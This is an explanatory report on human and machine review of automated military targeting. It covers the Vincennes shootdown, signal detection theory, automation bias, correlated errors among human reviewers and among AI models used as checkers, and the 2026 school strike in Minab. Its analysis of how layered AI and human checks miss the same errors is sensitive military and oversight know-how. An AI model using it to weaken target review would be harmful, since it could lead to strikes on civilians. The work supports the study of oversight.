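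The F-14 label began with a brief reading on a device that queried aircraft for identification codes. An operator had pointed the device at the area around Bandar Abbas and had to move it by hand to follow the airliner, so it may have picked up a reply from a different aircraft. The operator announced an F-14, and others repeated the label over the ship's internal circuits. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the control room questioned the label. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and its makers had never claimed that it could.

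A change of track number may explain the mistake about altitude. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Rogers asked about the aircraft by its earlier number, 4474. By then, Aegis had matched the airliner to a track from another American ship, USS *Sides*, adopted that ship's number for it, 4131, and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet. He was told that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

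This account is plausible but hard to confirm. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, treats the mix-up as one possible explanation. The official inquiry could not reconcile the reports of a descent with the tapes. Three other crew members supported the officer who reported the descent, but the inquiry could not establish that they had reached that view independently. Investigators also could not extract the data from the commanders' displays.

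Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude error had decided the outcome. In his endorsement of the inquiry, he wrote that the first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. The aircraft was still heading for the ship and was not answering warnings, and a climbing fighter could also have attacked. Crowe had an interest in defending the crew, but his argument has some force. Even without the F-14 label, the track would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile".

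Yet Crowe also called a climb or descent a potentially significant indicator. The U.S. Department of Defense report includes his recommendation that the large screens show the word "ascending" or "descending", and that the system separate crucial information from the rest, so that commanders would not have to look back and forth between displays.

The radar's altitude data was some of the best evidence that the aircraft was not attacking, so a general rule to distrust the machine would not have helped. Trusting the machine because of its reputation did not help either. David Carlson, the captain of the *Sides*, saw the same steady climb on his own radar and concluded that the aircraft was a civilian airliner, but he kept this to himself because he assumed that the *Vincennes*, with its more advanced system, had a better picture. Crowe's remedy for errors like the reported descent was to have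 a senior officer in the control room confirm important reports, especially those that arrive just as the captain is about to fire.

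## Whether human reviewers catch machine errors

Even with a good display, a reviewer must judge whether the software has identified a vehicle correctly. Psychologists have studied this kind of judgement for decades, mostly with students and simple images, and less often with cadets, radiologists and nuclear specialists. People in these experiments catch some machine errors but miss many others. They also reject a lot of correct advice, often in the same session.

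### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Suppose that every vehicle gives a reviewer some amount of evidence for "launcher". Launchers give more of it on average than other vehicles do, but the amounts vary and the two groups overlap. The reviewer approves a vehicle when the evidence passes a certain level, called the decision criterion. The distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations, is the reviewer's sensitivity, written d′:

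d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of launchers the reviewer approves, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other vehicles the reviewer approves. The function z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer is guessing, and a d′ of 5 means the reviewer's performance is nearly perfect.

The same measure applies to software. The launcher detector has a recall of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, which gives a d′ of about 3.6. Its d′ is about 3.4 at the stricter threshold of 0.9 and about 3.6 at the looser threshold of 0.2. Moving the threshold changes the detector's criterion but barely affects its ability to recognise a launcher.

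A reviewer should need less evidence to approve a vehicle that was more likely to be a launcher before the reviewer looked. If wrongly approving a vehicle and wrongly rejecting one are equally bad, the reviewer should approve when the evidence favours "launcher" by more than (1 − p) / p to one, where p is the share of launchers among vehicles of that kind. For the 145 labelled vehicles, p is 31 percent, so the evidence has to favour "launcher" by about 2.2 to one. Only five of the 9,855 vehicles without a launcher label are launchers, so the threshold for them is 1,970 to one. The reviewer should therefore be far more willing to approve a labelled vehicle, but only to the extent that these two ratios justify.

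If a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 checks the 145 labelled vehicles, the results depend heavily on how reliable the reviewer thinks the labels are.

| Share of labels the reviewer believes are right | Real launchers approved (of 45) | Other vehicles approved (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 44 | 76 |
| 31% (the true share) | 26 | 10 |
| 5% | 5 | 0 |

The reviewer sees equally well in every row. The top row shows automation bias, where the label has pushed the reviewer's criterion too low, and the bottom row shows algorithm aversion, where the criterion is too high. Even a careful reviewer with good eyesight ends up in the top row if they mistake a confidence score of 0.9 for a 90 percent chance of being right.

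### How much two judges should gain

A person and an aid who make independent errors should do better together than either does alone. The ideal team weighs each judge's evidence in proportion to that judge's sensitivity, and its own sensitivity is the square root of the sum of their squares:

d′ of the team = √(d′ of the person² + d′ of the aid²)

If the person has a d′ of 1.5 and the aid has a d′ of 2.0, the team can reach √(2.25 + 4), or 2.5. When half the vehicles are launchers and the criterion is neutral, the person alone would be right 77 percent of the time, the aid 84 percent and the team 89 percent. The team can reach 89 percent only if the person knows how strong the aid's evidence is in each case, not just its verdict.

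Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied signal detection theory to flight decks, power plants and automated factories, where an automatic monitor alerts a human operator. Later experiments measured how close people come to the theory's ideal performance. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, showed Australian volunteers images made of blue and orange dots, in a ratio of about 52 to 48, and asked which colour was more common. An aid gave its answer before each image appeared. The researchers correctly told the volunteers that the aid was right 93 percent of the time, and gave them feedback after every answer.

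| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Person alone | about 84% |
| Person with the aid | about 90% |
| Aid alone | 93% |
| Ideal team | about 96% |

The aid clearly helped, but the volunteers would have done better by copying it every time. In one version the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". Sensitivity rose by 0.48 with the number and by 0.55 without it, a difference well within chance, even though the number should have been valuable. Awarding points for correct answers also made little difference. Numbers of this kind can help, since McGuirl and Sarter's pilots had gained from seeing an aid's confidence change, but the volunteers knew only that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right, and had to work out the scale for themselves.

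The volunteers shifted their criterion towards the aid's answer, but not nearly far enough. Their overall accuracy was closest to that of a person who, when they disagree with the aid, adopts the aid's answer at random 93 percent of the time. But their pattern of answers did not fit that strategy or any other that Bartlett and McCarley tested, so the experiments do not fully explain the shortfall.

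People did even worse on a more realistic task. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), participants searched X-ray images of luggage for a knife, again with an aid that was 93 percent reliable. Their results came closest to those of a team that settles every disagreement by tossing a coin.

A person who settles disagreements with a machine by tossing a coin can appear to show both automation bias and algorithm aversion. Suppose the person is right 84 percent of the time and the aid 93 percent, with independent errors. In 1,000 cases they will disagree about 208 times, and the aid will be right in about 149 of those. By tossing a coin, the person will reject correct advice about 74 times and accept wrong advice about 29 times. An observer who counted only the wrong advice accepted would diagnose too much trust in the machine,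 while one who counted only the correct advice rejected would diagnose too little. Both would be mistaken, because the person has no attitude to the machine and cannot tell who is right when they disagree.

Other experiments have found the same shortfall. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) reports it in people deciding whether two photographs show the same face. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, found that people working with an aid used the available information much less efficiently than pairs of people did. Pairs may be more efficient because they can discuss how sure they are and why, but the abstract does not establish this.

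In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Teams tended to gain when the person was the better judge and to lose when the AI was, presumably because people who judge better than the AI also know better when to overrule it.

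The experiments in that analysis date from 2020 to 2023, and vision models have improved since. If software now names vehicle types more accurately than most reviewers, more targeting teams will lose accuracy by letting a person overrule the machine. This argument applies only to classification. A reviewer may have information the vision system lacks, such as that a friendly unit has moved into the area or that the "launcher" is parked at a construction site. Few of the laboratory tasks gave the person such information, so they probably understate what a well-informed reviewer can add.

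### Advice on what to strike

The closest laboratory counterpart to a targeting cell is a simulation by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, published in 2007. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, describe the design. Participants saw a map of enemy units, friendly units, artillery and a headquarters. They had to pick the most dangerous enemy unit and a friendly unit to attack it, with one of four kinds of help:

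| Type of help | What the participant saw |
|---|---|
| Information | Possible pairs of enemy and friendly units, with distances and similar facts |
| Low decision support | All possible pairs, in order of priority |
| Medium decision support | The best three pairs |
| High decision support | The single best pair |

The aid was right 80 percent of the time for some participants and 60 percent for others. When it was right, participants chose more accurately, and the more of the decision it made, the more it helped. Correct decision support also made them significantly faster. When the aid was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of decision support, but not with the information display. Accuracy fell most among participants whose aid was right 80 percent of the time.

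An earlier air-defence experiment by Crocoll and Coury (1990) similarly found that wrong advice did more damage when the aid recommended an identification than when it described the target and left the identification to the participant. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggest that people who receive only information keep looking at the underlying data because they still have to weigh the options, while people who receive a recommendation may stop thinking of alternatives the aid has not offered.

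Even the prioritised list had this effect, although it showed every option and left the choice to the participant. A threat-ranking list works in much the same way. A commander who truthfully reports having seen all the candidates may still have relied on their order.

The value of such an aid depends on how often it errs. If correct advice raises accuracy by 10 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 30, an aid that is right 80 percent of the time improves accuracy by 2 points overall, and one that is right 60 percent of the time lowers it by 6. The average also doesn't show who is harmed, since the gain may be launchers found sooner and the loss may be strikes on the wrong vehicle.

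### West Point cadets and civilians

Few experiments on trust in AI have used military participants. One exception, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university. The civilians came from nine countries and had done the same task in an earlier study.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a second opinion, which was right or wrong at random. The researchers attributed it to either an AI or a human analyst, and described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. Participants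 could then keep their first answer or change it.

The researchers based the main comparison on the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Estimated rate when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
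| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Average score in practice | 77% | 52% |

The 3.9 and 9.0 percent figures understate how persuasive the wrong advice was, because their denominators include rounds in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. The 8.3 and 18.2 percent figures come from a statistical model of the 870 rounds in which the AI was wrong. The model also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and participants' knowledge of and attitudes to AI, but most of the increase comes from the change of denominator. If the advice was wrong in about half the rounds, 3.9 percent of all rounds is nearly 8 percent of the rounds with wrong advice. The higher figures are more useful to a commander who wants to know how often a reviewer will go along with a mistake.

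The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues describe them as algorithm aversion and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias in both groups. But each of the nine versions of a round was about equally likely, and four involved an AI, so the cadets should have had about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The analysis includes 516, nearly all of them, so it can hardly be limited to rounds in which the AI contradicted the cadet. The 229 "rejections" seem to include many rounds in which a cadet answered correctly, the AI agreed, and the cadet kept the answer. The researchers also note that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The 44 percent figure is therefore not evidence that cadets rejected nearly half of the correct advice they received.

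The difference in automation bias is better supported, but its cause is uncertain. The civilians scored 52 percent in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has little reason to keep a first answer when a second opinion differs, so changing it may be reasonable. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. However, five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment may well have removed only part of skill's effect.

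The civilians also answered in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because recognising the aircraft takes no knowledge of technology. That is a fair point about the task, but less so about trust in AI, because in those three years chatbots gave millions of people first-hand experience of AI that was fluent and wrong. The cadets were slightly inclined to disagree that AI is more accurate than people, while the civilians were inclined to agree. West Point's training or the later survey date could explain this difference. The cadets were also all at one American institution, and 72 percent were men, compared with 43 percent of the civilians.

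One result suggests good judgement by the cadets. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested as when they were told it was still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person. The civilians responded about equally to all the descriptions. It is useful for reviewers to ask how well a system has been tested, although in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

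The cadets always judged the aircraft before receiving any advice, so the experiment could not test whether people overlook something because the software gives no alert. Real reviewers usually see the software's label first. Committing to an answer beforehand may also have made the cadets more willing to resist a bad one from the AI.

### When expertise helps

In *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories tested whether professional image analysts resist wrong labels better than students do. The study concerned nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether countries are using nuclear material as they have declared. Participants searched photographs for the curved cooling towers typical of many power stations. The photographs also contained smokestacks, windmills and plumes of steam. Simulated software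 drew a box around what it identified as a tower and was right 80 percent of the time.

Compared with having no help, online volunteers did better with correct boxes and worse with wrong ones. A small group of nuclear specialists also did better with correct boxes, but did no worse with wrong ones. A specialist knows that a boxed smokestack is not a cooling tower, whereas a novice may be unsure and defer to the box.

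Radiologists did not have the same protection. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The researchers made up a rating for each mammogram and presented it as an AI's. These ratings were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

| Experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
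|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the advice was wrong, the very experienced radiologists resisted it more than twice as often as the beginners, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. This result most likely differs from the Sandia result because the tasks were different. A specialist can easily recognize a cooling tower, while two competent radiologists can disagree about a shadow in a breast. Expertise seems to protect people much less when the image is ambiguous than when it lets them settle the question from the image.

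A launcher in a sharp overhead image may be more like the cooling tower, while a covered vehicle at the edge of a hazy image may be more like the mammogram. Experience with one kind of question also may not carry over to another. An analyst who can quickly tell two types of tank apart has no special ability to tell from above whether the men beside a pickup are fighters. Gastelum and colleagues similarly expect inspectors to behave more like novices when they encounter unfamiliar equipment.

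Experts and novices may also judge the software by the wrong errors. For *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), Müller asked participants to rate a simulated detector that highlighted people near railway tracks. Where those people stood in relation to the tracks affected the ratings most, although Müller had told participants that the system could not take this into account. Müller also cites earlier work in which people underestimated a detector's reliability after it failed on images that seemed easy to them.

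Reviewers who remember Maven labelling clouds as school buses may distrust it on images where it does well. It is more dangerous when a detector's errors look reasonable, such as mistaking cranes for launchers, because reviewers who have seen only errors like these may not trust it any less.

### Hurry, workload and rare targets

Time pressure reduces what a reviewer can learn from an image. Suppose the reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 has to work so fast that d′ drops to 0.5. With unlimited time, the reviewer approved 26 of the 45 launchers and ten of the 100 other vehicles. To keep approving 26 launchers, the hurried reviewer has to lower the criterion and will approve 39 of the other vehicles. If the reviewer instead tries to minimize total errors, they should reject nearly everything, approving about four launchers and three other vehicles. Either way, the review loses most of its value, even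 though someone still looks at every vehicle.

When time is short, it can be rational to rely more on the software. A reviewer who can hardly tell a launcher from a lorry in the time available should give more weight to a detector that can. More reliance under time pressure is therefore not proof of automation bias. But the hurried review then provides little independent protection against the detector's errors, and a commander who counts it as a separate safeguard is mistaken. The 20-second checks that B. described in Gaza are an extreme case.

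Workload has a similar effect, and a reviewer may not notice it. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers carry out several flight tasks at once while an automatic system monitored the engines. The volunteers caught far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. They caught most of the failures when monitoring the system was their only task. People with other urgent work evidently shift their attention away from a system that seems to be working. In a targeting cell, that other work includes answering radio calls, choosing weapons and reviewing the next item in the queue.

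People are more likely to miss things that are rare, even without a machine. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for a tool among other objects. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in 100 did. Later work by Wolfe's group attributes this mostly to a change of criterion. After many empty images, people need more evidence before they report a tool, and they give up searching sooner.

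Part of that change is sensible, since under the signal-detection model a stricter criterion reduces total errors when targets are rare. But it also increases misses, and in airport security or a search for missile launchers a miss may be much worse than a false alarm. The effect should be strongest among vehicles the software has not labelled, where launchers are rarest.

The Sandia researchers found that targets the software missed were harder for people to catch than shapes it marked wrongly. In a second task, people looked for a T with a centred crossbar among similar shapes with off-centre ones. They could check a wrongly placed box by looking inside it, but when the software missed the T, they had to search the whole image, and they often failed to find more than half of the unmarked targets.

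Gastelum and colleagues therefore recommend setting software to produce more false alarms and fewer misses. This setting is better suited to nuclear inspections, where a colleague can take another look, than to a list of targets for attack.

### Why the last errors are the hardest to catch

In the Sandia study, people's overall accuracy was 79 percent with no help and rose as the simulated software became more accurate. Even software that was right only half the time helped somewhat. But the more accurate the software was, the fewer of its remaining errors people caught. They also answered faster, which suggests that they were searching less.

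The signal-detection model predicts a similar result even for a perfectly rational reviewer. Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 checks 1,000 launcher labels, knows exactly what share of them are correct, and treats both kinds of error as equally bad.

| Share of labels that are right | Wrong labels | Wrong labels caught | Wrong labels that get through | Real launchers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
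| 60% | 400 | 274 | 126 | 92 |
| 90% | 100 | 24 | 76 | 12 |
| 99% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

When 99 percent of the labels are right, a vehicle that looks wrong is still probably an odd-looking launcher, so the reviewer approves it. The share of errors the reviewer catches falls from 68 percent to about 1 percent. Fewer wrong labels get through in total, so the more accurate software is still the better choice. But the reviewer now contributes almost nothing, because approving practically every label is the right decision under these assumptions.

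The only assumption a commander can change is how bad each kind of error is. If a wrong strike counts as 100 times as bad as rejecting a real launcher, the same reviewer should catch about eight of the ten remaining errors, but would also reject about 226 of the 990 real launchers. Removing this trade-off requires better evidence about each vehicle, because vigilance cannot remove it while the reviewer's sensitivity stays at 1.5.

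Real people also adjust how hard they look, as well as how readily they approve. A reviewer who has seen 500 correct labels in a row comes to see checking as wasted effort. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues give the example of Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who tested the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system in 2016. McNeill wrote that he had become so comfortable with it that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls. This was a few weeks before the first fatal US accident involving Autopilot. Because the system had worked smoothly for him, he had no practice in noticing when it was about to fail.

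Some newer laboratory work seems to point in the opposite direction. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested aids that were 60, 85 and 96 percent reliable and found that only the two more reliable aids improved people's performance. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 participants, people fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, so they relied too little on the best aids when those aids could have helped them most.

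As an automated aid improves, people follow it more often and so accept a larger share of its mistakes, but they still follow it less than they should and so reject some of its correct answers. Telling reviewers to trust the system less would reduce the first problem but worsen the second, and telling them to trust it more would do the opposite. Reviewers can improve on both counts only if they have information that distinguishes the wrong labels from the right ones. For the crane with its long boom, a second look at the same image may not provide it.

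## Why several checks can miss the same error

Several people usually check a launcher label before a strike. An analyst reviews the vehicle, a supervisor approves the analyst's finding, and a lawyer and a commander then read the file. If these people err independently, each removes most of the errors that the previous one missed, but if they tend to err on the same vehicles, the later checks may remove very little.

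### From labels to approvals

The share of approved targets that are wrong depends on how many labels of each kind survive every check:

wrong share = (F × f₁ × f₂ × …) / (F × f₁ × f₂ × … + T × t₁ × t₂ × …)

F and T are the numbers of false and correct labels. Each *f* is the share of false labels that a check passes, and each *t* is the share of correct labels it passes.

In the hypothetical region, the detector produces 45 correct launcher labels and 100 false ones. The table shows what happens to these labels under different kinds of review. All the reviewers' rates are invented.

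| Review | Launchers approved | Other vehicles approved | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 100 | 69% |
| One reviewer, who passes 90% of correct and 20% of false labels | 41 | 20 | 33% |
| One reviewer who relies more on the software and passes 95% and 50% | 43 | 50 | 54% |
| Two independent reviewers, who each pass 90% and 20% | 36 | 4 | 10% |
| The same first reviewer, then a second who passes 98% and 80% of what the first approved | 40 | 16 | 29% |

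When reviewers rely more on the software, they wrongly reject two fewer launchers but approve 30 more ordinary vehicles. An independent second reviewer cuts the share of approved targets that are wrong from 33 to 10 percent and rejects about four more real launchers. In the bottom row, the file carries two signatures, as with the independent reviewer, but the second reviewer sees the old image the first reviewer used and knows that a colleague has already approved the target. This reviewer rejects hardly any launchers, but removes only four of the 20 remaining errors.

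Multiplying the rates in the bottom row works only because 98 and 80 percent describe labels the first reviewer had already approved. A tester who gave the second reviewer a fresh sample, without the first reviewer's decisions, might measure 90 and 20 percent. Multiplying those rates would give an error rate of 10 percent among approvals, but the real figure is 29 percent. Testers can multiply separately measured rates only if the checks err independently.

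### Which improvement helps most

Starting from the bottom row, a commander could try to improve the detector, the first reviewer or the second.

| Change | Launchers approved | Other vehicles approved | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 16 | 29% |
| The detector finds all 50 launchers | 44 | 16 | 27% |
| The detector makes 50 false alarms instead of 100 | 40 | 8 | 17% |
| The first reviewer passes 10% of false labels instead of 20% | 40 | 8 | 17% |
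| The second reviewer passes 40% of the remaining false labels instead of 80% | 40 | 8 | 17% |
| The second reviewer is fully independent and passes 90% and 20% | 36 | 4 | 10% |

Halving any of the three rates for false labels has the same effect, because the formula multiplies them. It is therefore best to reduce whichever rate is easiest to reduce. If the second reviewer mostly copies the first, making the second review independent helps most, and this may require only a newer image and a rule that the second reviewer can't see the first decision. If there is only one reviewer, or later reviewers can't get their own evidence, it is better to give the first reviewer more time and better images.

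A better detector matters most when the reviewers can hardly tell a launcher from a lorry. If they approve 90 percent of detections, whether right or wrong, the share of approved targets that are wrong stays at 69 percent, however many reviewers must approve each one.

The table assumes that the reviewers' rates stay the same when the detector improves, which may be too optimistic. If the 50 false alarms that disappear are obvious lorries, the reviewers would have rejected most of them anyway, so the number of wrong approvals will hardly fall.

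### Why separate reviewers make the same mistakes

Reviewers can make the same errors even if they never speak to each other. Suppose that 80 of the 100 false labels are on ordinary lorries, which a reviewer approves 5 percent of the time, and 20 are on mobile cranes, which a reviewer approves 80 percent of the time. The reviewer approves the labels on four lorries and 16 cranes, which is 20 percent overall, as before. A second reviewer with the same rates, working alone from the same images, rejects nearly all of the four lorries but approves about 13 of the 16 cranes. Multiplying the two overall rates of 20 percent would have given only four remaining errors.

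Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two checkers who judge the same false claims:

share that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If two reviewers each pass 20 percent of false labels, both pass 4 percent of them when ρ is 0 and 20 percent when ρ is 1. In the crane example, ρ is about 0.56.

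Knowing how often each checker errs isn't enough to tell how often they will all miss the same error. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of two checkers, one that accepts 10 percent of false claims and another that accepts 5 percent. If their errors are independent, 0.5 percent of false claims will get past both, but if their errors overlap completely, 5 percent will.

Two reviewers can make the same error because they look at the same image or consult the same out-of-date database record. Shared training can also mislead them both. If they learned to recognise launchers by their long tubes, both are likely to mistake the crane's boom for a tube and approve the crane as a target. A lawyer who works from the analyst's written description may have no chance of noticing the boom.

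Reviewers who see an earlier approval also feel social pressure to agree with it. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from a bag of detonators to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Portland, Oregon, who spent two weeks in custody. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Analysts Faulted in Arrest of Portland Lawyer*, a panel of forensic experts found that a high-ranking supervisor had bungled the examination and that two colleagues were afraid to contradict him.

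The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General also listed the unusual similarity of the two prints among the primary causes. The second and third examiners therefore had a senior colleague's answer and a hard case, in which people have the least evidence of their own to weigh against such an answer. The Inspector General supported blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know what the first concluded, with some non-matching pairs included as decoys. Without decoys, the second examiner would receive only supposed matches and could guess the first examiner's conclusion.

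### Research on two-person checks

People may also check less carefully because they assume someone else is checking, which psychologists call social loafing. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews earlier experiments on this. In one, volunteers verified the decisions of an automated system in a simulated chemical plant. Two people together did not verify significantly more decisions than one person alone.

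Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes a similar result with an unreliable automated aid. Students ran a simulated flight alone or in pairs. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, although the students' other instruments were always correct. On average, the students missed 1.85 of the events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions, and working in pairs made no significant difference to either figure. However, the second student also had multiplication problems to solve, and only the first could respond to events, so the experiment is better evidence about a busy assistant than about a full second review.

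Cymek's own experiments were more encouraging. Volunteers searched 320 images for a rare letter "E", in a task modelled on reading mammograms. People working alone found 40 percent of the letters. Pairs who could not see each other's marks found 71 percent between them, slightly more than the 64 percent expected if each person had independently found 40 percent. Knowing that someone else would search the same images evidently did not make them careless.

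Two reviewers checking launcher labels are looking for wrong labels, which are rare, and either reviewer can stop one by objecting. Pairs in Cymek's study also made nearly twice as many false alarms as people working alone. In targeting, that would mean rejecting more real launchers.

In a second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from a partner. The marks were all correct for the first three quarters of the images and then stopped, as if the partner had tired. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first inspectors. But once the marks stopped, second inspectors found about as many letters as people working alone, and the pairs still found 67 percent of the letters.

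In an earlier experiment, people who had several tasks at once and could see a reliable partner's results checked much less. Cymek suggests that workload may explain the difference. A targeting cell is closer to the busier experiment. The partner's marks in Cymek's second experiment were also never wrong. The volunteers could find what their partner had missed, but they never had to overrule a wrong mark, as a second reviewer must do to stop a false launcher label.

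Many hospitals require two nurses to check a dose of medicine. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites observations in which nurses did more than 90 percent of the required checks, but only about 1 percent of the checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors.

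Patient Safety Learning's *Associations between double checking and medication administration errors* (2020), however, reports that errors were less common and less serious when nurses double-checked a dose without being required to. People may check better when they choose to, but nurses may also do voluntary checks mainly when they have more time, which could itself prevent errors.

The wider evidence is limited. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found 13 studies. Three were of good quality, and only one of those linked double-checking to significantly fewer errors. These results show that an organisation can follow its two-person rule almost perfectly and still gain little from it. Hardly any of the checks that researchers observed were independent, however, so the results do not show that a second check is useless.

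### A second model as a check

AI models often learn from similar data and tend to fail on the same inputs, so a second model can miss the same error as the first. Its advantage over a human reviewer is that fear of a supervisor or fatigue after hours of video won't affect its output.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, combined object detectors on images from a driving simulator. One detector alone was correct on 81 percent of the objects, counting missed objects and false detections as errors. When they added an older version of the same detector, at least one of the two was correct on 84 percent. Adding a detector with a different design raised this to 92 percent.

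However, a less accurate detector that was also built differently raised the figure only to 85 percent, so a different design was not enough by itself. These percentages are upper limits, because when two detectors disagree, someone still has to work out which is right.

In earlier experiments with simpler image classifiers, reported in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help…?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) found that networks' errors had a correlation of about 0.60 even when the networks had different training data and designs. At that correlation, if two checks each passed 20 of the 100 false launcher labels, about 14 would get past both, compared with four if the checks were independent. Giving the networks different views of the object reduced the correlation more, but did not remove it. Training them to disagree could reduce it to zero, but made each network less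 accurate.

Larger panels of models have the same weakness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families on how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, whereas nine independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) found that 17 models that answer questions about images were worth 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On 1.5 to 6.5 percent of the questions, the best model was right but the others outvoted it.

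Buying the second model from another company helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 under one method of reading the models' judgements. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and under another method it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. The models' accuracy mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

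More accurate models may also make more similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. The overlap was greater among the more accurate models. These models are still better checkers because they make fewer errors in total, but agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

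Correlations between pairs of checks can also understate how often all the checks fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 language models on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 5.2 percent of the problems, more than twice the 2.3 percent expected from the pairwise correlations. The result is based on only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

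Most of these experiments used exam-style questions or everyday images, so the exact correlations may not apply to overhead images of launchers. But the causes of those correlations, similar training data and inputs that are hard for every model, are probably present there too.

Machines' errors are more like one another's than like people's. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) found that image classifiers made judgements more like one another's than like people's, even when the training labels or the underlying network changed. *LAION-C* (2025) measured the overlap between the images that people and vision models got wrong. It found values between 0.15 and 0.45, where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is complete overlap.

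A human reviewer should usually be a more independent check on a vision system than a second vision system, even one that is more accurate than the person. The reviewer may lose much of that independence if the screen already shows a box labeled "launcher" around a crane.

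## Strikes on wrongly identified targets

Several reviewers can also miss a wrong label that comes from military records rather than a vision system. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. US military records still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces.

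### The strike on the school in Minab

US officials said the first air strikes of the war came at 9.45 that morning, and a provincial governor said the school was hit an hour later (Amnesty International, 2026). In between, teachers phoned parents to collect their children. An Associated Press reconstruction describes a father who fetched his 10-year-old son and offered two younger relatives a lift. They told him their own father was on the way. About ten minutes after leaving, he heard the explosions.

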